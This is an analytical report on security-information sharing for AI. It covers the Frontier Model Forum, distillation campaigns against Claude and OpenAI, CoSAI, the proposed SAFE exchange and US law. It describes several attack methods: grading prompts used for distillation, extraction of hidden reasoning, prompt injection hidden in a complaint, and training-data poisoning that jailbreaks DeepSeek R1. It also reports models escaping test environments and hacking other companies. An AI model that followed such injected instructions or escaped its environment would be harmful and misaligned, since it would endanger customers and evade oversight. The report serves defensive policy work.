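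The Frontier Model Forum has meanwhile made one of its tools public. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for rating jailbreaks that could help people carry out cyberattacks. The method scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Without a common scale, companies may respond to the same jailbreak with very different urgency. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

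### Copying models through thousands of accounts

Adversarial distillation is the only case in which outsiders can follow the cooperation in any detail. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. It is an ordinary technique when a company uses it on its own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese competitors of distilling its model, Claude, against its terms. Anthropic counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 13 million by MiniMax, through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 690 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily make.

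The individual requests often looked harmless too. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. The prompt looked suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The companies bought access through resellers, which mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

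Anthropic could see a good deal without help from other companies. Accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and metadata on some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

Anthropic could not see the same people's activity on other companies' services. In some cases "industry partners" had observed the same actors and behaviour there, which helped Anthropic identify who was responsible. Anthropic in turn began sharing technical indicators (traces of an attack that others can search for) with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It concluded that "no company can solve this alone". By its own account, though, the partners mainly corroborated what Anthropic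 had found, and it does not credit them with discovering any of the three campaigns.

On the same day, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) publicly described common methods of copying a model. In one, the copier asks a model to grade other answers and explain its grading in detail, then uses the explanations as training data. Researchers also use models as graders for good reasons, so a provider that blocked every such request would block legitimate customers too.

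In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. It shows that the Forum's channel has had at least one practical use, but not how many indicators the companies exchanged or whether the other three members took part.

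Pooling indicators should help in principle. Suppose each provider investigates any group of linked accounts larger than 100, and a copier opens 80 accounts at each of three providers. The copier stays below the limit everywhere, but if the providers compare the internet addresses behind their suspicious accounts, they find one group of 240. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI warned in a joint advisory that Chinese companies use this tactic, spreading their operations across providers so that no single one would detect them. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see.

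### Did the cooperation reduce copying?

Nobody has published evidence that the reported cooperation helped to reduce copying, which has continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation whose earliest known activity was in the first week of July 2026, three months after the report of cooperation. The operators manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models to extract reasoning that the company withholds from users, rather than breaking into a database. OpenAI linked part of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence for this.

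One campaign in July cannot show that sharing failed. There might have been more copying without sharing, and providers that look harder for copying will also find more of it. To measure the effect of sharing, the companies would need to publish figures such as the number of campaigns that one of them detected because of another's warning.

The clearest measured improvement came from one company's own engineering. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes its defences and the lessons it thinks others could use. In an internal test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's figures, reported in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). OpenAI now scans the instructions its models send to software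 tools for leaked reasoning. If a user edits an earlier message, it also discards the reasoning that followed, so the user cannot get the model to reveal it in a new context.

The test covers only one way of copying a model, and a competitor can still train on ordinary answers. The defence also has a drawback for honest customers. O'Shei objects that developers need to see an agent's reasoning, which is often the first sign that the agent is going wrong. But a fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is much stronger evidence than anything available for the shared channel, and it suggests that a large provider can achieve a lot alone.

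### Who gains from stopping it

The companies present distillation as a safety problem. They argue that a copy acquires a model's abilities without its safeguards, so criminals could use it for cyberattacks or to develop weapons. OpenAI's experiments give this some support, since smaller models it trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security tasks than those trained on summaries.

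The companies also have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, because a competitor that copies their work can offer a similar product without paying the full cost of developing it. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that the two companies were also warning policymakers about powerful models with downloadable weights, and points out that companies with closed models could benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. The safety argument may still be right, but these companies would want to stop distillation even if it were wrong.

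Independent observers disagree about how much the copying matters. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, found strong evidence that Chinese companies were doing it, but thought it unlikely to be the sole or even the main reason they kept up with American ones (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The NSA, CISA and FBI instead called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The agencies may know things that Toner, who relied on public information, did not. But the scale of the copying is better evidence of how much the Chinese companies wanted the outputs than of how good their models would have been without them.

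Distillation is also an unusually easy problem for rivals to cooperate on. The culprits are outside the group, all three companies lose money to them, and admitting to being a target is not very embarrassing. In the two-firm example, a firm loses little by sending such a warning and benefits directly if a common competitor is stopped. Sharing is much less attractive to a company that finds a serious flaw in its own product, particularly if customers might leave for a rival. Success against distillation would therefore be weak evidence that companies share their worst problems.

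The effort may even carry some risk for the six-person software company. Toner warned that measures against distillation are likely to catch legitimate customers too. If providers also pool their suspicions, a small developer could lose access to several models at once because of one mistaken flag. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so a developer under false suspicion might get worse answers without knowing why.

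### Should governments build on this channel?

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, made the case for existing arrangements to a US House subcommittee in June. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) recommends strengthening the channels that companies and government already have, on the grounds that building on trusted relationships will be faster and more effective than starting new institutions. The Forum's history supports the claim about speed. Its six members took about a year to agree on terms, and a larger body that included government could easily take longer. But Meserole runs one of the existing channels, and the advice does not favour new bodies such as the AI-ISAC that the US government has planned.

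Meserole also urged channels to favour useful reports over numerous ones, so that important warnings do not get lost. This is good advice for jailbreaks, which somebody has to read and test. It fits distillation less well, because an account that sends 690 harmless questions is not worth reporting by itself, but thousands of such accounts may reveal a campaign. A channel could handle both by having software compare indicators in bulk and sending people only the reports that need judgement. Companies would also need to know what antitrust law lets them exchange, and Meserole asked for guidance on distillation in particular.

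The most obvious complaint comes from smaller developers, who cannot join. There are good reasons to keep the group small. More members would make a leak more likely, and the six-person company could not retrain its rented model even if it knew about every jailbreak in the collection. The company may also benefit indirectly. If Google tells OpenAI about a jailbreak and OpenAI trains its model to resist it, everyone who rents that model gets the protection.

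However, this indirect benefit does not reach developers who rent models from companies outside the Forum, or those who have already downloaded a model, because their copy does not improve when its maker learns of a new attack. Developers outside the Forum also have no direct route for sharing information with its members. If fraudsters start by attacking small customer-service products, the members will hear about it only if one of those products' developers tells them.

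Outsiders also cannot check whether the channel works. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how members implemented and used the agreement. The two accounts that the Forum published in 2026 did not make this clear. The Forum has good reason to keep the attacks themselves secret, since a leaked jailbreak may keep working for months. But it could still publish totals, such as how many warnings its members sent in a year and how many led to a fix, along with how quickly the warnings arrived, without helping an attacker or identifying the sender.

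This matters more because the Forum is not run independently. Its members are the companies it serves, and they have little reason to publicise a year in which they shared almost nothing. Three of them, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, plan to take self-government further by creating a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy think tank IAPS, argues that the industry's own defences against distillation are necessary but not sufficient and that government should intervene.

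Government control of the channel could make members less candid, the danger the Forum's May brief describes. An outside auditor might be a workable compromise. For other sensitive information about AI, Toner suggests auditors who work inside a company under a confidentiality agreement. An auditor at the Forum could read the exchanges, check what the members did with them and publish only the totals.

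## What do the open coalitions publish, and does it reach small developers?

The open coalitions publish free guidance, catalogues of attacks and some software, all available to developers who cannot join the Frontier Model Forum. Attackers can read this material too, so most of it is advice that stays useful for months rather than warnings about attacks in progress. One group has proposed a confidential exchange for incidents, but it does not appear to be running yet. It is unclear how many small developers use what the coalitions publish.

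### What each body offers the refund assistant's developers

While the six-person company is designing its assistant, it could start with OWASP's list of risks for applications built on language models. *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*, an unsigned review, reports that OWASP added a separate top ten for agents in December 2025. OWASP is also drafting a scoring system that extends CVSS, the usual severity scale, to account for what agents can do. This makes sense, because a trick that would only change a chatbot's tone can cost the company money if the assistant is able to issue refunds.

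MITRE's ATLAS, the catalogue that Musser and colleagues reviewed in 2022, describes attacks from the attacker's side. By October 2025 it contained 66 techniques, grouped under 15 attacker goals, and 33 case studies, according to *The AI Threat Mitigation Playbook*, another unsigned guide. One of its newer techniques is "Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool". A developer can check whether an outsider could use each technique on their product. In October 2024 MITRE also launched an initiative for sharing anonymised incident reports.

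If the fraud has already happened, the company could turn to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Google announced CoSAI in July 2024 with 13 other companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI (Adkins and Venables, 2024, *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*). OASIS Open, a standards consortium, hosts it.

CoSAI's guide to responding to incidents, from late 2025, comes with playbooks, which are step-by-step workflows for particular attacks. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* lists one for prompt injection that arrives through several channels and another for detecting poisoned training data. The playbooks are in a standard format that security software can process. Much of the guide seems to suit larger organisations. The *AI Incident Response Framework* includes a chart of who is responsible for what in a security operations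 centre, which a company of six does not have. Its engineers could still follow the playbooks by hand.

In its review of its second year, CoSAI (2026) lists five other publications:

- a paper on signing models, so that customers can check where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it (September 2025)
- a paper on the security of the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools (January 2026)
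- a report on the security of large groups of agents (March 2026)
- guidance on giving agents identities and controlling what they can access (April 2026)
- a framework for dividing responsibility for an AI system's security (May 2026)

The last of these could help settle who should have prevented the sofa fraud. Signing is useful too, although LiteLLM's malicious October release was signed. The January paper covers 40 threats in 12 categories, according to *AI Security Standards in Q1 2026*. It's thorough, but a team of six may mainly want to know which five to deal with first.

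### Sharing tools as well as advice

Advice only helps developers who find it and act on it, while a shared tool can also protect people who have never heard of the group behind it. NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop and share open security tools. NVIDIA's announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, describes several contributions from members.

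One is Safetensors, a file format for model weights from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Some older formats allow a file to run hidden code when it is loaded, which a Safetensors file cannot do. If the six-person company downloads a model in this format, it gets that protection without reading any guidance. The format does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. It is several years older than the Alliance, so the Alliance deserves little credit for it.

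Organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing share the use of a tool. CX Today describes the project as using advanced AI models to find large numbers of vulnerabilities in software and infrastructure, with outside organisations helping to test and improve defences. Such a project will mostly find ordinary software flaws, so it protects machine learning systems mainly by securing the code around the model.

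Lending a tool can be easier for a company than sharing what it knows. The company can let others use a model without explaining how it trained the model, so it reveals less to competitors than it would by describing a defence. But it can also decide who gets access and withdraw that access later.

The six-person company can benefit without having access to the tool. If somebody uses the tool to find a flaw in a library the company relies on, and the maintainers fix it, the company gets the fix with its next update. The maintainers are probably the bottleneck, because they have to deal with a report for each of the hundreds of flaws a tool can find. CX Today describes two other projects that work on repairs. IBM and Red Hat are backing Project Lightwell with $5 billion to get fixes for open-source software to users faster. The Athena coalition, led by the security company Chainguard, uses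 AI to find flaws in open-source projects and coordinates the fixes.

NVIDIA argues that defenders need tools they can inspect and run themselves. It points to Hugging Face, which had to analyse an intrusion in July with an open-weight model because closed AI tools blocked the work. This is a good reason to have an open model available, but NVIDIA also has a commercial interest because it sells the chips people use to run such models. Its announcement asked policymakers not to impose blanket restrictions on open models.

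### Following a report through SAFE

On 4 August 2026, members of the Alliance published a draft plan for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which organisations would confidentially report incidents and near misses. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

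Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes what members would have to report, including an AI system that enters another organisation's systems without authorisation, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised. Members would also have to report certain near misses. The draft is mainly about agents that do something they should not, whether or not an attacker caused it, so it might not cover a refund for a sofa that nobody bought.

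Suppose instead that a fraudster hides an instruction in a complaint, and the six-person company's assistant replies with the home addresses of 40 other customers. An engineer notices on Monday morning. The company is a member of SAFE, and the deadlines run from the moment of discovery. Cybersecurity Dive reports the 72-hour limit, and Axios reports the rest.

| Deadline | What the company does |
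|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the furniture shop |
| Thursday morning (72 hours) | Has notified customers of any credible exposure of their data |
| Friday (four business days) | Sends SAFE a first confidential report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, if appropriate |
| 90 days | Provides an update on its repairs |

The company also has to preserve the evidence. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), this could include prompts, logs, the agent's tool use, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and any human approvals. A company that does not keep logs would have little to send.

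SAFE's reviewers would then try to work out which safeguards had failed, without assigning blame. They might have similar reports from three other companies that use different models, and find that in all four products the assistant could open any customer's record, when it only needed the record of the person it was talking to. The common weakness would be in the permissions, so a better model would not fully solve the problem.

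SAFE could turn this finding into a reusable test that sets up two fictional customers, hides an instruction in the first one's complaint, and fails any product whose reply contains the second one's address. It could also publish a detection rule that raises an alarm when an assistant opens several customers' records in one conversation. Another small company could use both without knowing who reported the problem or seeing the fraudster's exact words. This makes leaks less harmful, because a rule about permissions helps defenders much more than it helps attackers.

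The draft's possible recommendations for agents that reach real systems by mistake include blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear what the agent is allowed to do.

Suppose that the assistant tried to open the other customers' records but the company's code blocked the request. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that near misses like this will be SAFE's most valuable reports because nobody would otherwise publish them. The argument is convincing, but near misses are easy to overlook, since somebody at the company would have to read the logs and care about a request that did no harm. SAFE would also need a sensible threshold for reporting, because a popular assistant may receive failed attacks every day.

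### How SAFE differs from aviation reporting

The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as an example of what such a scheme can do. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have used it to confidentially report things that went wrong or nearly did. NASA's analysts remove the names, look for hazards and send out alerts. The airline regulator is a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, which generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, though not for accidents or crimes.

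By contrast, Axios notes that SAFE offers no formal safe harbour to companies that disclose damaging details. The six-person company would be describing a mistake that its customer, the furniture shop, might sue over. Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But Soriano was speaking a week after the draft appeared, before anyone had to report anything through it.

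A pilot can decide alone to write to NASA, but an engineer who reports on a company's behalf will probably need approval from managers and lawyers. Each report to NASA is voluntary, whereas members of SAFE would have to report certain events by a deadline. This requirement would make it harder for companies to leave out embarrassing incidents, but it may also discourage them from joining.

Justin Boitano, another NVIDIA executive, compared the software around an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it can monitor everything the agent does. The comparison is helpful but mixes up two parts of aviation safety. Flight recorders mainly serve official accident investigators, who have legal powers, while NASA's system relies mostly on voluntary written reports. SAFE would ask for voluntary reports backed by something like recorder data. An agent's logs can also reveal more about a business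 than a plane's altitude and speed, since they may contain customers' messages, passwords and details of how the product works.

Lessons also transfer more easily between aircraft of the same type than between AI products, whose models differ and change often. SAFE's plan to recommend controls partly avoids this problem. For example, a rule that an assistant may open only one customer's record should still work after the company switches to a new model.

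### Who is missing from the Alliance

SAFE was still a draft on 2 September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. The Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it at that point as a "Current Request for Comments". The Alliance does not appear to have announced by early December that SAFE was accepting reports, so there are no results to judge it by.

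The move dealt with an early complaint that a single company largely directed the group, which Vaughan-Nichols (2026) found "a little troubling" in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*. Under the draft, no vendor or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings either, and government agencies could take part only as observers.

Another complaint, which is harder to fix, is that some major AI developers have not joined the Alliance. *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent at the launch. The Alliance had grown to more than 120 organisations by August, but NVIDIA's list of partners in late October still included none of the three, nor Meta. Of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, only Amazon and Microsoft were on the list.

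This matters little for the Alliance's tools, which work whether or not Google has joined, but much more for SAFE. Cybersecurity Dive points out that SAFE was proposed after OpenAI and Anthropic models escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic stay out, SAFE will not receive their accounts of such events. Application developers who rent their models could still report problems, but they can see only what happened inside their own products.

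Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all helped to found CoSAI, so the absent companies are not avoiding open coalitions altogether. But publishing guidance through CoSAI commits them to much less than reporting their worst incidents within four business days would. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the major model developers need to take part and that the industry needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its limits. Such rules could also make companies more willing to report incidents, because they would better understand what liability they might face.

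### A letter without commitments

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* on 27 August. More than 100 organisations signed at first, and the total later passed 150, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. The letter is mainly about attacks that people carry out with AI, for example on hospitals and water systems, and contains little about attacks on AI systems themselves.

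The signatories recommend actions to four groups. Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and security companies should make AI-powered defences available to critical services. Governments should pay for defence where essential services cannot afford it, and leading AI companies should provide access to models, "significant funding" and practical help. The letter contains no commitments, deadlines or specific investments, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes.

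A hospital's head of security could still show a letter like this to the board when asking for a larger budget, and journalists could later ask the AI companies how much funding they had provided. But the letter gives the six-person company no information about an attack and no tool to stop one, so it should not count as evidence that companies share security knowledge.

### Do small developers use any of this?

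Some open-source maintainers are involved. NVIDIA's list of partners includes the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, and vLLM, which makes software for running language models. However, joining an alliance does not show that a project uses what the alliance publishes, and very small companies are hard to find on the list.

CoSAI's review of its second year covers its publications and new partners but not how many developers have used the guidance. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* reports that more than 7,300 people had enrolled in a free course by OpenSSF, the foundation's open-source security group. The course covers the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, rather than attacks on AI. The figure also doesn't show how many people finished the course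 or worked for small firms. At most, it suggests that thousands of people will sign up for free security training when a law gives them a reason to.

Earlier studies of practitioners give some reason to doubt that this material reaches small developers. None of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed knew of the defensive tools that already existed. Awareness may have improved since those interviews, which took place before the coalitions published any of this material, but developers who hadn't found the free toolkits available in 2023 could just as easily miss the free playbooks available in 2026.

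Small developers are therefore probably more likely to benefit from the shared tools than from the documents. A developer who downloads a model in a safe format, or updates a library after its maintainers fix a flaw, benefits without knowing that a coalition exists. To help test this, CoSAI could survey small firms about whether they have used a playbook, and the Alliance could count the projects that run its tests automatically.

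Large companies have other reasons to take part. They can influence standards that their customers may later expect them to meet, and promote their own products. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that many of the new initiatives are trying to set industry standards before governments pass laws. These motives may help explain why companies keep launching new groups when it is unclear who uses the existing groups' work, but they do not make the guidance wrong.

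### Too many alliances, and a proposal for one starting point

CX Today reports that businesses are struggling to tell which of the many alliances suit them and how the alliances' work fits together. Brian Gracely of Red Hat, which helped draft SAFE and is a partner in Project Lightwell, acknowledges that customers may be confused for a while but expects competition to improve the support they get. That may be true for a bank with staff who can compare the options, but a team of six is more likely to ignore them all.

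The groups' members also overlap. Eight of the 13 companies that Google named as CoSAI's other founding members also belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance. This could make coordination easier, since the same companies can pass work between the groups, but the same specialists may have to attend twice as many meetings. CoSAI has tried to reduce duplication by adding OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance and another open group, the AI Alliance, to the committee that steers its technical work.

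Gekker and colleagues propose a resource hub, a single curated website that would link to the most useful tools and guidance. A short "Start here" section, for software developers who build with AI but are not security experts, would cover common failures, basic checks and safe ways to build common features.

Each entry on the hub would list what a tool is and isn't good for, and the date of its last review. The hub would link to existing databases such as MITRE ATLAS instead of building new ones. Gekker and colleagues think that one person or a small team could start it.

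The paper's panel of experts ranked the hub first for cost-effectiveness. Fourteen people scored the proposals at a workshop, and seven others judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The score combined a proposal's importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing. It reflects expert judgement about a plan, and nobody measured whether a hub makes products safer. The paper does not list the hub among the recommendations that might be profitable for its authors' own companies.

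The panel ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second for importance, but left the hub out of its top ten. The experts seem to have liked the hub largely because it would be cheap and easy to build. Somebody would still need to keep it up to date, since a page that recommends an abandoned tool could do more harm than no page. The six-person company could not rely on even a well-kept hub to learn about an attack that began this morning, and its engineers would still need time to follow the advice.

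## What do governments and the law add or prevent?

Unlike a coalition, a government can protect companies from lawsuits over what they share and fine them for withholding information. The United States has mostly relied on legal protection, while the European Union has added compulsory reporting. As of December 2026, the newest US channel for sharing information covers flaws that AI finds in other software, not attacks on AI systems, and the EU's reporting requirements don't cover most small incidents.

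### Where the American channels stand

| Channel | Who can take part | What they exchange | Does it cover attacks on AI systems? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI playbook (January 2025) | AI providers, developers and adopters | Voluntary reports of incidents and vulnerabilities | Yes | Guidance only, from an agency that has since lost many staff |
| AI-ISAC (proposed July 2025) | Undecided, but probably AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies | Threat intelligence, vulnerabilities and incident reports | Yes, along with attacks carried out with AI | No sign of a launch |
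| Gold Eagle (July 2026) | Anyone can report a flaw; the government has not named the participating companies | Software flaws, many of them found by AI, and fixes for them | Only through flaws in the ordinary software around a model | Operating |

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, helps companies defend themselves. Its playbook explains how to report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what the agency may do with a report. CISA says about 150 specialists helped shape the playbook during two exercises based on realistic scenarios. Of the three channels, this one fits the refund fraud best. The six-person software company could use the playbook to work out what to tell the agency about the hidden text.

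The company might struggle to find a contact at CISA. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that the agency had never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. An industry source said staff cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported in November that CISA was missing from a new group on AI security. Experts warned that, without the agency, the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

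Gold Eagle has more political support. In July, Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) described a new group of AI developers and essential services but did not name it. The group is almost certainly Gold Eagle, since the article cites the same presidential order and official as other accounts of that week's announcement. The White House (2026) presented Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, set up under an executive order of 2 June.

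The Treasury Department hosts Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. Anyone can report a flaw to Gold Eagle through VINCE, a platform that the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gold Eagle then removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Engineers from government and industry decide which to fix first, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

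This process would work well for a coding error in a library such as LiteLLM, but not for hidden text that tricks a model, because there may be no patch to distribute.

Experts disagreed about how well Gold Eagle would handle even ordinary flaws. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collected their views a month after the launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought that checking reports and sending fixes to everyone affected would be valuable. But she doubted that the centre behind VINCE had enough analysts, so reports might wait weeks or months. She also pointed out that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. Alex Stamos of the AI security company Corridor saw no need for the programme at all and wanted the government to restaff CISA instead.

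Stamos works in the industry he was defending, and both experts were judging a programme that had barely started. The concern about analysts still seems serious, because AI can produce reports much faster than people can act on them.

People who report vulnerabilities also have to pick the right portal. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, CISA has accepted reports only through a newer platform, VINCE-NT, since 17 November, although the older platform still reaches the Carnegie Mellon team. A small developer could easily send a report to the older platform and wait for CISA to act on it.

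### Does AI need its own sharing centre?

The AI-ISAC would cover attacks on models more directly, but it has made little visible progress. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration asked the Department of Homeland Security to create it with two other federal offices. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector, as Cybersecurity Dive notes. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was still moving through the government. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he knew of no timeline. The centre does not appear to have opened by early December.

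In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose connecting the developers of the most capable models with national security agencies. They worry that someone will secretly tamper with a model so that it serves an attacker. They report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. The developer of DeepSeek R1, a language model from China, trained the model on this text, which then let users get past its safeguards.

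The case helps explain why supporters of a new centre think existing bodies miss AI-specific incidents. Nobody had broken into a bank or a hospital, so no sector's ISAC had an obvious reason to record it. Banerjee and Aarne also imagine a far worse attack, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding model so that it writes exploitable bugs into American software. In their scenario, the developer discovers this only nine months after release. A centre might shorten the delay by combining what the developer knows about its training data with what intelligence agencies know about the attackers, but only if at least one of them had noticed something.

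In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, argues against a separate ISAC for AI. It says that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate ISAC for phishing. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, and ISACs in different sectors exchange information. The government can now send these ISACs any intelligence it has about AI threats.

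IT-ISAC's argument is a good one for attacks carried out with AI, since a bank's existing ISAC can warn other banks about a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. But the argument hardly covers attacks against AI systems, such as poisoned training data. An ISAC may also be willing to discuss AI without having expertise in attacks on it. For example, the National Council of ISACs considered a working group on how to use AI responsibly, according to Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*.

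IT-ISAC and the Frontier Model Forum, whose director likewise prefers existing channels, also have an interest in keeping this work. Their warning about duplication is still reasonable. Andersen shared it, and also worried that if the government designed the centre badly, the industry would later set up its own parallel group.

Suppose a bank and a hospital rent the same model, and the same hidden text tricks both of their assistants. The bank tells FS-ISAC and the hospital tells Health-ISAC. Somebody then has to notice that both incidents involve the same model and send the text to its provider. This takes a few specialists and a reliable contact at each provider, but not necessarily a new membership body. A small AI team serving all the existing ISACs could probably start sooner than a new body. It would be less suited to the two-way exchange of intelligence between AI developers and security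 agencies that Banerjee and Aarne want most.

### What the 2015 Act protects

Whichever body receives a report, the sender's lawyers will want to know whether anybody could use it against their client. In the United States, much of the answer depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. (The Act and the agency have the same initials, which causes a good deal of confusion.)

A bank that wants to tell a competitor about an internet address that criminals used to attack it might fear a lawsuit, an accusation of collusion, or trouble with its regulator. Under the Act, the address is a "cyber threat indicator", and a filter that blocks it is a "defensive measure". *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Act gives companies liability, antitrust and confidentiality protections for sharing either one, as well as protection from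 regulatory enforcement. These protections apply whether companies share with each other or with the government.

The legal protections for sharing threat information come with conditions. A company has to share the information for a cybersecurity purpose, and it must first remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. This could take some work when the attack is on a language model, because the log may contain customers' messages. Companies also can't use the antitrust exemption to exchange prices or customer lists.

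Most importantly, the Act protects sharing information about a failure, not the failure itself. If the six-person company's assistant gives out 40 customers' addresses, those customers can still sue over the leak. In Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, a lawyer warns that reporting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Act should reduce this risk, but Wiley's lawyers advise companies to check whether it fully covers what they do through Gold Eagle.

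As of 5 December 2026 the Act is in force, but it expires on 11 December unless Congress renews it. It first lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress restored it in November until the end of January 2026, and in February renewed it until the end of September. A law approved on 2 September extended it to 11 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

Hardly anybody in the dispute over renewing the Act objects to the sharing itself. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act, refuses to support a long renewal unless it includes limits on government pressure over online speech. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups have asked Congress to extend the Act for ten years. The House put a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence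 bill, but the Senate did not.

The uncertainty seems to have done less damage than these groups' warnings might suggest. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said there had not been "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share or sharing more.

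Daniel is better placed to see what existing members do than to count the companies that never joined. Existing members can also rely on their contracts and habits, and the Act still protects information they shared while it was in force. New programmes are more exposed, and a White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. A company deciding whether to join would reasonably want to know how long its legal protection will last.

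### Do jailbreaks and poisoned data count?

The Act's definitions do not mention AI-specific attacks, so lawyers have to fit them into general terms. A cyber threat indicator can describe a vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. The threat behind it must involve an unauthorised effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of an information system or the information in it.

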